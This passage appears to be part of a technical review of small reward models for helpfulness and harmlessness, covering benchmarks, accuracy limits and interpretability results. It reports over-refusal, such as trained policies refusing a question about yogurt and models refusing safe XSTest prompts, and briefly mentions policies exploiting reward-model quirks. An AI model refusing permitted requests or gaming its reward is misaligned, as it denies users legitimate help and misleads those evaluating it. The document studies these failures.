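In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a single policy on prompts that included the desired reward weights. They compared methods by hypervolume, the area of the helpfulness–harmlessness plot that a method's policies match or beat, measured from a fixed corner. Their method scored 10.2, ahead of Rewards-in-Context at 9.3, weighted-sum PPO at 9.0 and rewarded soups at 8.9. The comparison put weighted-sum PPO at a disadvantage because they trained it at only five weights but tested the other methods at eleven, and extra points can only increase the area. They acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence than their reward model scores.

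Lee and colleagues trained a policy, MAESTRO, using PPO with rewards from Ray2333's two models. They trained it most on the reward weights that currently gave it the lowest total reward. The table shows their results on BeaverTails prompts alongside the computing times that Yang and colleagues reported for the HH data.

| Method | GPU hours, Yang and colleagues | GPU hours, Lee and colleagues | Hypervolume, Lee and colleagues |
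|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum PPO | 1,477 (5 weights) | 102 (11 weights) | – |
| Rewarded soups | 623 | 18.5 | 8.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 153 | 20.1 | 6.6 |
| MAESTRO | – | 9.0 | 10.6 |

The hours can be compared within each column but not across the two, because the teams used different graphics cards and datasets. Rewards-in-Context took a quarter as many hours as rewarded soups in the first experiment, but slightly more hours than rewarded soups in the second, where it also did worse. Its advantage seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

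Lee and colleagues then rescored the same responses with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context did much worse on both HH and BeaverTails prompts and fell well behind the methods that used reinforcement learning. The researchers think this is because Rewards-in-Context learns to reproduce the scores of two specific models.

The second set of scores also showed that the GPT-2 harmlessness model wrongly rewarded refusals of innocent questions. When the weights favoured harmlessness, policies trained on HH prompts refused questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The new harmlessness model penalised these refusals. All the methods produced them, so comparing the methods only on the training rewards would not have revealed the problem. It did not arise on BeaverTails, where most prompts are harmful and a refusal is usually right.

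### Who should grade the result

If a policy learns to exploit a quirk in its reward model, that model will give it a high score for doing so. Using the same model for training and testing is still common, partly because it takes few extra resources. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025), for example, lists Ray2333's models among those it uses "for training and evaluations".

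A developer with only one dataset can split it and train a reward model on each half. Bai and colleagues did this, using one model to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. The two models' scores were similar early in training and then gradually diverged, with the one used for training giving higher scores. This check can catch quirks specific to one half of the data, but both models will share any bias present throughout the dataset.

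Another option is to grade the trained policy with a larger reward model. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trained policies with 4-billion-parameter reward models and graded them with 32-billion-parameter ones. The larger models probably make fewer mistakes, but both sizes come from the Qwen family and may make some of the same ones.

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) trained a 350-million-parameter policy by imitation and DPO, so it needed no reward scores during training. It graded the results with OpenAssistant's 435-million-parameter reward model instead of GPT-4, because GPT-4 has usage limits and can give different answers to the same question. The reward model's scores are repeatable, though they may be wrong.

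Other researchers use a large language model as an outside judge. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts and rated the new method's responses at least as good as those of each of three alternatives 67% to 70% of the time, on average. The paper concludes that its gains do not come from exploiting the reward model. But counting ties as successes weakens the evidence, since both sides can score above 50% when ties are common. *Reward Auditor* (2025) used GPT-5 to compare policies on only 100 prompts, so chance could shift a win rate by up to 10 percentage points either way.

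Asking people is slower and more expensive, but it directly measures the preferences that the reward model is supposed to predict. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare successive versions of a policy and found that it improved, but less than the reward scores predicted.

### Reward models, model judges and written rules

Research from 2025 and 2026 uses all three as sources of reward, sometimes together. Trained reward models remain common in academic work. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues still used reward models built on the seven-year-old GPT-2. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) trained one reward model to score each quality separately, then combined the scores into a single reward for GRPO. This requires only one network but lets developers see which quality raised or lowered the total.

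A large language model can also provide the reward during training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged responses against a written constitution for one reward and rated their helpfulness for another. Running a large model on every training response is expensive, however. These are research experiments, so they are weak evidence of how often developers of released open assistants choose each approach.

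Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded how harmful the trained models' answers were. Even a capable judge can make mistakes, so the researchers had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from a different developer, regrade a sample of 300 requests. The two judges agreed closely (kappa of 0.88), and the comparisons between the trained models came out the same. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of one judge, though both could make the same mistakes.

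## How accurately small reward models judge helpfulness and harmlessness

Small reward models reach 64% to 75% pairwise accuracy on held-out HH pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The shortfall from 100% comes partly from the models' mistakes and partly from wrong labels, and the two are hard to separate.

### Held-out HH pairs

Ray2333's GPT-2 large helpfulness model scores 72.6% on its test pairs, and the harmlessness model scores 73.7%. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 models from six starting models, with three runs for each kind of training data. The table shows these models' accuracy on held-out pairs of the kind they were trained on.

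| Model | Parameters | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |

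Model size explains only some of the differences in accuracy. Tanwar and Atanasova's GPT-2 large has six times as many parameters as their GPT-2 small but is no better at judging helpfulness. Ray2333 also started from GPT-2 large and scored 3.5 points higher, so the training settings mattered more here than 650 million extra parameters. Tanwar and Atanasova used a single learning rate, which may have been too high for GPT-2 large. Its results also varied the most between runs.

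With test sets of this size, chance can move a score by about 1.1 points either way on helpfulness and 1.8 points on harmlessness, so the four largest models are hard to tell apart on harmlessness. Every model scores lower when it learns to judge both qualities, for reasons given in the next section.

### How noisy labels limit the score

Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers 63% of the time, which is about what one would expect if each person had a 75% chance of giving the majority's answer on every pair. A model that always predicted the majority's answer would then match 75% of the labels, and no model could do better. It would also match a worker's choice more often than a researcher does, because a researcher sometimes disagrees with the majority.

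A limit of 75% is the most favourable case. If people were unanimous on 26% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, two people would still agree 63% of the time, but the best possible model would score only 63%. The HH data contain both clear and arbitrary pairs, so by this reasoning the limit is somewhere below 75%.

Small models still reach 73% to 75%. One likely reason is that the sample behind the 63% figure was harder than the full test set. Another is that the same few dozen people supplied most of the training and test labels, so a model can learn preferences of theirs that the researchers don't share, such as favoring replies with links.

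Bai and colleagues found signs that their largest reward model had both averaged the crowdworkers' judgments and learned their habits. On roughly 320 pairs that the researchers relabelled, the model agreed most often with the crowdworkers, as expected. But it also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which it probably would not have done if it had learned only the workers' quirks.

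Accuracy is also higher where the intended answer is clearer. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Anthropic's reward models reached 86%, and the mean human score was 75%. Measuring the highest achievable accuracy on the HH data would require several independent labels per test pair, and the released files contain only one. Until someone measures it, a gain of one or two points near 75% could be a large part of the improvement still possible. A score of 90% on the original labels would be reason to suspect that the model had been trained on the test pairs.

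### Anthropic's early results on size

In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained seven reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the last. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each step, a pattern called log-linear. For helpfulness data they fitted

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training pairs. Taking these as natural logarithms, the whole 4,000-fold range of sizes is worth 5.8 percentage points. Doubling the model adds half a point and doubling the data adds one, so twice as much data helps about as much as a model 4.4 times the size.

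For the 118,000 released helpfulness pairs, the formula gives an accuracy of 69.2% at the size of GPT-2 large and 72.1% at 52 billion parameters. Ray2333's helpfulness model and SmolLM2-1.7B both score above 72.1%. This suggests that better starting models and settings can raise accuracy as much as a very large increase in size. It doesn't show that a 1.7-billion-parameter model judges better than a 52-billion-parameter one, because the test sets differ somewhat and the formula is a rough fit to one series of training runs. The trend with size was less regular outside the helpfulness data. On comparisons of summaries, behaviour changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters.

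The earlier calibration test showed that score gaps predict people's choices well on ordinary pairs. Bai and colleagues then tested only pairs where both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high scores tend to be close together.

A reward model trained on all three tranches of data showed the same decline, scoring 74% on test pairs from the base tranche, 70% on the rejection-sampled tranche and 67% on the online tranche, which had the best assistants. This complicates training, because a policy that improves will produce more of the responses that its reward model ranks least accurately.

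### What the benchmarks ask

HH accuracy measures how well a model predicts the choices of one group of workers. Benchmarks use other prompts, often ones where the right choice is easier to justify.

| Benchmark | Task | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2024) | Pick the better of two responses in chat, reasoning and safety | 50% |
| RM-Bench (2024) | Pick the better of two responses when their styles differ | 50% |
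| RMB (2024) | Pick the more helpful or more harmless response, from two or from several | 50% for pairs, less for larger sets |
| RewardBench 2 (2025) | Pick the one good response out of four in five areas, and score equally good answers alike in a sixth | 25%, except in the sixth |

RewardBench's pairs come from older tests. Some are easy, such as an answer from GPT-4 Turbo against one from the much weaker Alpaca-7B. In others, the wrong response is a fluent answer to a slightly different question. Tanwar and Atanasova list 740 pairs in the safety part. The model should prefer a refusal in 490 of them and an answer in the other 250, where the request only sounds dangerous.

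RM-Bench has three difficulty levels. The better response is more elaborately written in the easy pairs, the styles match in the normal pairs, and the worse response is more elaborate in the hard pairs. A model that favors elaborate responses scores below 50% on the hard pairs. RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and in its harder half a model must score the best response above every other response in its set.

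Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished messages from real chatbot users. The reward model has to pick the good response out of four, which is much harder than picking it out of two. A model with an independent 80% chance of ranking the good response above each bad one would rank it above all three only 51% of the time (0.8³). Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

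Each safety question in RewardBench 2 has one response that declines the request and three that comply. A reward model that always preferred the refusal would score very well, so these questions cannot detect over-refusal.

The sixth part, Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model is graded on whether it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and whether the right answers' scores are closer to each other than to those of the wrong answers. Scores of 2.0 for red, 1.8 for green and 0.5 for brown meet both conditions. Scores of 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5 meet only the first, because the gap between red and green is larger than the gap between green and brown. A policy trained on this second set of scores would learn to say "red" every time. Guessing gets close to zero on Ties, because random scores almost never put all the right answers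 on top.

The overall score averages the six parts equally, so the 102 Ties questions count for as much as the 495 about staying on topic.

### The same training at four sizes

Published reward models usually differ in size, data and method at once, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. It is easier to isolate in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, because Liu and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models of different sizes on the same 26 million curated pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models are comparison points for the two smaller ones.

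| Test | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.2 | 90.3 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| RewardBench 2, average | 61.3 | 68.3 | 75.5 | 78.2 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 84.4 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 94.0 |
| RewardBench 2, staying on topic | 79.4 | 88.5 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2, factual accuracy | 58.2 | 65.8 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 77.0 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 49.1 |
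| RewardBench 2, ties | 34.0 | 48.7 | 67.4 | 72.9 |
| RMB, most helpful response | 68.4 | 72.0 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| RMB, most harmless response | 69.1 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 54.8 | 59.7 | 67.9 | 70.1 |

Even the smallest model does well on safety, with 84.4% accuracy, but it makes about 16 errors per 100 questions, compared with 6 for the largest. A developer who filters data with the smallest model would therefore make about two and a half times as many mistakes.

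Factual accuracy depends more on size. A reward model can penalise a wrong date only if it has stored some information about the right one, and a network with fewer parameters stores fewer facts. Scores on Ties more than double across the range of model sizes, which suggests that the smallest models have strong arbitrary preferences among equally good answers. Mathematics scores hardly change between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and seem to depend more on the starting model. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama in mathematics.

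On RMB, helpfulness and harmlessness improve by similar amounts, 8.1 and 6.7 points. Harmlessness is no easier than helpfulness on this benchmark, even though the smallest model scores well on RewardBench 2 safety. Recognising the one refusal among four responses is probably simpler than finding the least harmful response in a varied set.

Among the Qwen3 models, factual accuracy and Ties scores improve most between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Skywork's Llama models improve sharply at slightly smaller sizes. Going from 1 to 3 billion parameters raises their RewardBench 2 average from 64.3 to 74.7, safety from 87.3 to 93.1 and factual accuracy from 60.9 to 76.2. The 3-billion-parameter model's average is within a point of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's. A developer who can run the 3-billion-parameter Llama model has little reason to choose the 1-billion-parameter one.

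### What better data can replace

Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model averages 75.2 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averages 73.8 with about 40 times as many parameters. The smaller model scores higher on all but the two versions of RewardBench.

The next table compares the two on the parts of RewardBench 2. It also includes a baseline from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), an ordinary reward model trained without the new method that the paper proposes. Like Skywork's model, the baseline starts from Qwen3-1.7B.

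| Part of RewardBench 2 | Qwen3-1.7B, 2026 baseline | Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | INF-ORM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 27.6 | 65.8 | 74.1 |
| Precise instructions | 23.1 | 45.0 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 40.4 | 72.7 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 44.4 | 89.1 | 96.4 |
| Staying on topic | 30.3 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Ties | 6.1 | 48.7 | 86.2 |
| Average | 28.7 | 68.3 | 76.5 |

The two models built on Qwen3-1.7B are 40 points apart on average, and the gap is almost the same at 0.6 billion parameters (22.4 against 61.3). These gaps show that parameter count is a poor guide to a reward model's accuracy. The projects may differ in more than their data, so the gaps can't be attributed to curation alone.

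Skywork's small model is slightly ahead of the 70-billion-parameter model on mathematics and precise instructions and close to it on staying on topic. It trails by 7 points on safety, 8 on factual accuracy and 37 on Ties. Skywork's first-generation model with 8 billion parameters, trained on far less data, also beats the small model on safety (93.3) and Ties (74.1). So good data seems able to make up for size in recognising a response that follows the request, but much less so in judging factual accuracy or giving equally good answers equal scores.

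Training on the HH data alone isn't enough for a model to do well on these tests. When trained for helpfulness, SmolLM2-1.7B scores 36% on factual accuracy, even though it is the best of Tanwar and Atanasova's models on held-out helpfulness pairs. Averaged over model sizes, their three kinds of model score between 27% and 33% on factual accuracy, not far above guessing.

The helpfulness models scored 87% and 96% on two RewardBench subsets where one response is plainly better. On pairs where the worse response answers a similar but different instruction, they scored only 23%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which means they usually preferred the worse response. They have learned to recognize what a helpful answer looks like, but don't check whether it answers the question.

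### A very small encoder

Pan's TinyRM has the most surprising safety result for its size. The table gives accuracy on the original RewardBench.

| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM specialists | 400 million | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| TinyRM specialists | 150 million | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 |
| TinyRM, one model for everything | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
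| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 435 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 |

TinyRM's safety specialist is 16 points ahead of OpenAssistant's model and within 4 points of a model 175 times its size. The comparison isn't like for like, as Pan acknowledges. TinyRM receives both responses at once, while the official test has a reward model score each one separately. Receiving both should make the task easier, because the model can compare them directly instead of placing each on a scale that also has to work for every other response.

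Much of the lead also comes from specialisation. The safety specialist was trained only on safety data, about 42,000 pairs. When Pan trained a single model of the same size on all the data, it scored 79.2 on safety, less than 6 points above OpenAssistant's model.

OpenAssistant scores 38.5% on reasoning, which is worse than guessing, so it tends to prefer the wrong solutions. But it beats TinyRM on chat, the area closest to helpfulness in the HH data. Pan raised TinyRM's chat score to 83.9 by first training it on ordinary conversations, and suspects that a shortage of good open conversational comparisons limited its performance.

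### How far the benchmarks agree

A 3-billion-parameter model from Ray2333's GRM series ranked 23rd on the RewardBench leaderboard in September 2025, just ahead of a well-known 8-billion-parameter model, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). The 2-billion-parameter version ranked 40th.

Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and on newer tests. Overall, models that scored higher on RewardBench tended to score higher on the newer tests too. But as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, results on the other tests could improve, worsen or stay the same. For example, LDL-Reward, a 27-billion-parameter model, scores 95.0 on RewardBench, ten points above Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter model. On the six other benchmarks, LDL-Reward averages 67.0 and the Skywork model averages 68.6.

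One cause is that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Developers may also have tuned their models to this well-known test. Malik and colleagues raise this possibility because the scores of models they trained matched more closely across the two versions of RewardBench than the scores of other developers' models did.

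The newer tests may overlap with Skywork's training data, since most reuse prompts from existing evaluations, by Malik and colleagues' count, and Skywork's training pairs come from public sources. Among Liu and colleagues' seven benchmarks, only RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference use new prompts written by people. Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model scores 8.2 points below the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM on RewardBench 2 and 3.4 points above it on PPE Preference. Overlap therefore can't explain the smaller model's whole lead, but the claim that it beats a 70-billion-parameter model depends a good deal on which tests go into the average.

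Whether larger reward models score higher can also depend on what the test measures. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models predict what a particular person would prefer. On questions about art and entertainment, InternLM's 1.8-billion-parameter model scored 48.5%, its 7-billion-parameter model 66.0% and its 20-billion-parameter model 63.2%. Skywork's 1-billion-parameter model scored 62.1%, close to InternLM's largest. No model tested, including the large commercial ones, scored above 76% in any subject.

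Benchmark scores are most useful for choosing a model for best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills. The quality of the models' picks correlated strongly with their RewardBench 2 scores (0.87). Wang and colleagues point out that choosing among responses from a single model is harder than a typical benchmark question, because the responses are so alike.

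A small reward model can still be good enough to score worked solutions to mathematics problems. In *Pause and Reflect* (2026), Skywork's 3-billion-parameter model gave about the same accuracy as two 8-billion-parameter models in roughly half the time. On one set of school-level problems, accuracy was 88% with the smaller model and 87% and 86% with the larger ones.

RewardBench 2 scores are a much poorer guide for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Reward models with very low scores produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, as long as the reward model suited the policy being trained.

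A reward model's match to the policy mattered more than its benchmark score. When the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, or had been trained on a different kind of prompt, results dropped sharply, even if it ranked near the top of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own starting model. That advice is easier to follow with a small reward model, since retraining one takes far less compute.

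## Why one small model struggles to learn both qualities

Training on helpfulness and harmlessness pushes a reward model's scores in opposite directions. Bai and colleagues measured this by training each model on 42,000 pairs from the HH data, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one quality did far worse than chance on test pairs for the other.

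A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would still get about half the harmlessness pairs right by chance. A model that does much worse must have learned a pattern that holds in one dataset and fails in the other. That pattern is probably compliance. The reply that does what the user asked usually wins in the helpfulness data and usually loses in the harmlessness data, so a model that has seen only helpfulness pairs ranks most harmlessness pairs backwards.

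To rank both kinds of pair correctly, a model has to classify the request as ordinary or harmful before it scores the reply. Bai and colleagues suggest that their mixed models do something like this. Errors in classifying the request then carry over into the scores. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, and every pair compares an answer with a refusal. People prefer the answer 90% of the time for ordinary requests, and the refusal 80% of the time for harmful ones. The table shows the score gaps that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss.

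| Requests the model classifies correctly | Gap when the request looks ordinary | Gap when the request looks harmful | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.20 for the answer | 1.39 for the refusal | 85% |
| 80% | 1.15 for the answer | 0.66 for the refusal | 71% |
| 50% | 0.20 for the answer | 0.20 for the answer | 55% |

A model that interprets requests poorly is less accurate and gives scores that are closer together. The narrower spread may be why Anthropic's mixed models were slightly under-confident.

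Larger models are better at learning both qualities. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness pairs ten times their normal weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for a 52-billion-parameter one. They also found that harmful requests were easier to tell from ordinary ones in the internal activations of larger models, which fits the idea that reading the request is the hard part. Adding comparisons of summaries to the HH data did not reduce their large models' accuracy, so learning two tasks at once was not in itself the problem.

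### When refusing is the wrong answer

Over-refusal means refusing a safe request. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to gut a fish. It also contains 200 unsafe questions with similar wording. For example, a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model refused 38% of the safe questions outright when used with its original system prompt. It refused 24 of the 25 that named a safe setting such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model reacts to particular words.

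RewardBench turns XSTest questions into preference pairs, each with a refusal and an answer. Tanwar and Atanasova ran their 54 reward models on these pairs.

| Training data | Accuracy where refusing is right | Accuracy where answering is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

A model that ignored the question and always preferred the refusal would score 100% where refusing is correct and 0% where it isn't. The harmlessness-only models come close to that, and the helpfulness-only models come close to the reverse. Tanwar and Atanasova stress that mixed models often do worse than single-objective ones. This is true when they are compared with the single-objective model suited to the test, but here only the mixed models respond much to what the user asked.

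The specialist models also differ on pairs unrelated to danger. The harmlessness-only models scored 18% on an easy set of ordinary instructions and 74% on a set where the worse reply was a good answer to a slightly different instruction. The helpfulness-only models showed the reverse pattern. Tanwar and Atanasova take the 74% as a sign that harmlessness training makes a model harder to fool. A simpler explanation is that it trains the model to score elaborate, eager replies lower, which happens to give the right result when the worse reply is the eager one. The 18% on easy instructions fits this explanation better.

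The next table breaks down the mixed models by size. The second column shows the estimated accuracy lost by mixing, which is the difference between a mixed model's accuracy on held-out HH pairs and the average accuracy of the two specialists, weighted by the number of test pairs of each kind.

| Mixed model | Cost of mixing, points | XSTest, refusing is right | XSTest, answering is right | Dangerous requests, refusing is right |
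|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 6.0 | 69.7% | 66.1% | 15.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 4.1 | 89.6% | 67.3% | 35.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.1 | 98.1% | 68.1% | 69.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 4.6 | 80.5% | 62.5% | 37.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.3 | 90.5% | 59.6% | 47.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 5.2 | 88.1% | 59.7% | 44.3% |

In the SmolLM2 family, the accuracy lost by training on both qualities nearly disappears at 1.7 billion parameters. In the GPT-2 family, this loss doesn't shrink steadily with size, though results varied a lot between the mixed runs of GPT-2 large. The extra capacity mostly helps where refusing is right. Accuracy on those questions rises by 28 points from the smallest SmolLM2 model to the largest, compared with 2 points where answering is right. The largest model still scores a refusal above an answer for about a third of the safe questions.

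Mixed models are also much better at rejecting answers to offensive requests (87% on average) than to dangerous ones (42%). They seem to have learned to recognize harmful words better than harmful meaning. Offensive messages often contain slurs, but a request for bomb-making instructions can be phrased like a request for a recipe.

### What a mixed model keeps

Tanwar and Atanasova also asked how much of the specialists' ability survives in a mixed model. They took all the test items that at least one specialist had judged correctly and counted the share that the mixed model also judged correctly. They call this share behavioural retention:

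retention = items right for the mixed model and at least one specialist / items right for at least one specialist.

Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests. It reached 0.96 on one set of ordinary instructions and 0.87 on offensive requests. But it was only 0.24 on pairs that included a good answer to a slightly different instruction, and 0.25 on staying on topic.

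These low retention figures don't prove that mixing destroyed a skill, since the specialist may have been right only because of a blanket preference. The specialists nearly always disagree on a pair about refusing, so one of them is almost always right, and the mixed model has to match that one. On the XSTest questions where answering is right, retention is 0.68, close to the mixed models' accuracy of 64%. A model that guessed at random would retain half of the two-choice items.

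Even on items the mixed models got right, their scores were closer to zero than the specialists' scores. A model that often has trouble distinguishing one kind of request from the other would produce scores like these.

### Neurons that serve both qualities

To find where the conflict arises, Tanwar and Atanasova looked at neurons, the units in a network's layers whose activations vary with the text. For each reward model, they averaged every neuron's activation over data for the quality the model was trained to judge, and kept the 10% with the highest averages as the neurons tied to that quality.

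The helpfulness and harmlessness neuron sets overlapped by about 50%. Random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer overlapped by 30%, so chance explains much, but not all, of the overlap.

Tanwar and Atanasova then switched neurons off by setting their activations to zero. Without its harmlessness neurons, a harmlessness-only model lost about 12 points on harmlessness tests and improved slightly on helpfulness tests. Without its helpfulness neurons, a helpfulness-only model lost 7 points on helpfulness tests and gained about 5 on harmlessness tests. They conclude that each set of neurons supports one quality and suppresses the other.

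The XSTest results suggest a more modest conclusion. In harmlessness-only models, switching off the neurons lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 71.2% where refusing is right and raised it from 5.8% to 32.8% where answering is right. Both figures would also move towards 50% if the damage merely weakened a strong preference for refusing, because a model that is right 6% of the time has little room to get worse. The experiment still shows that these neurons carry the preference, since switching off randomly chosen ones had less effect.

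In the mixed models, they switched off three groups of neurons separately.

| Neurons switched off in the mixed model | Change on harmlessness tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| In both specialists' sets | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| In the harmlessness set only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| In the helpfulness set only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

The shared neurons make up less than 5% of the network but matter far more than the others. This may be partly because neurons that activate strongly on both kinds of data are highly active in general, and removing them would make any model worse.

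Tanwar and Atanasova also used activation patching to check whether the shared neurons do the same job for both qualities. They copied the activations of these neurons from a helpfulness-only model into a mixed model and recorded whether accuracy on each test went up or down, then did the same with activations from a harmlessness-only model. A test scored +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

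On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons had an average score of −0.50, compared with +0.38 for both randomly chosen neurons and neurons in only one specialist's set. So the two specialists use the shared neurons in conflicting ways, and a mixed model has to compromise. On helpfulness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.04 and random ones +0.09, a difference too small to show a conflict. The score also doesn't reflect how far accuracy moved.

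These results come from one dataset and two model families, one of them from 2019, with no model above 1.7 billion parameters. They also vary between models. Switching off the harmlessness neurons lowered SmolLM2-1.7B's scores on harmlessness tests by 24 points but barely changed GPT-2 large's. Tanwar and Atanasova treat this as a peculiarity of GPT-2 large. Ray2333's two widely used reward models are built on GPT-2 large, so the account of shared neurons may not apply to them.

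### How the HH data teach refusal

Bai and colleagues traced much of their difficulty to the data. On a red-teaming prompt, a reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. The policy only has to recognise that a request is harmful, which is easier than learning to help. In one early training run, the policy's harmlessness scores rose to the very top of the range found in the human comparisons, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the ordinary range.

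They would have preferred an assistant, nicknamed a "hostage negotiator", that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. But workers picked the more harmful reply and the chat continued from there, so after the opening exchange the data rarely contain a good response to a harmful request. The audit found only about one in eight chosen replies acceptable, which is consistent with this.

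The Bradley-Terry loss makes this gap in the data worse. If a bare refusal beats a harmful answer in one pair and a thoughtful explanation beats a harmful answer in another, the model learns to score both highly, but neither pair shows which should score higher. The model then ranks them by the features they share with other chosen replies. Chosen replies in the harmlessness data tend to be short and often fail to engage with the request, which favors the bare refusal.

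Anthropic tried early on to have workers pick the better reply, but they made mistakes because they found it confusing to provoke a model into harm while rewarding it for resisting. Bai and colleagues concluded that the task would need clearer instructions.

### What assistants learn from the same data

Chehbouni and colleagues tested what models learn from the HH data by training them on it with DPO. DPO uses no separate reward model, so the results reflect the data rather than a particular reward model. The team chose three older base models with little or no safety training, so that any refusals would come from the HH data. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen replies for one pass, then trained it with DPO for two.

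The three training sets were the helpfulness half alone, the full data, and the full data without the 4% of pairs whose prompts contain one of 50 identity terms. For each XSTest question, 25 responses were sampled. After training on the helpfulness half alone, all three assistants refused less than 1.5% of the safe questions and less than 1.5% of the unsafe ones.

| Assistant | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | Difference |
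|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | All HH data | 33.7% | 61.2% | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 large | Identity terms removed | 23.2% | 49.2% | 26.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | All HH data | 16.0% | 44.2% | 28.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Identity terms removed | 17.2% | 39.3% | 22.2 |
| OPT 2.7B | All HH data | 26.0% | 62.5% | 36.6 |
| OPT 2.7B | Identity terms removed | 21.4% | 59.3% | 37.9 |

Harmlessness data made the assistants refuse unsafe requests more often than safe ones, but GPT-2 large still answered about four in ten unsafe prompts and refused a third of the safe ones. Some responses were also wrongly counted as refusals, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and the assistants had learned to say that they were sorry but didn't understand the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2 large's responses after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on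 helpfulness data alone.

The researchers put each of the 50 identity terms into XSTest's questions about discrimination to see whether the model refused safe prompts about some groups more often. GPT-2 large refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". These differences broadly follow how often each term appears in the two halves of the HH data.

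Removing the 4% of pairs that contain identity terms lowered refusals of safe prompts for almost every group, which seems to confirm that the model had linked the terms themselves with harm. But removing them didn't repair the data. For GPT-2 large, refusals of unsafe prompts fell by about as much as refusals of safe ones (last column of the table), so the assistant became more willing to answer in general and no better at telling the two apart.

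### Whether the conflict is inherent

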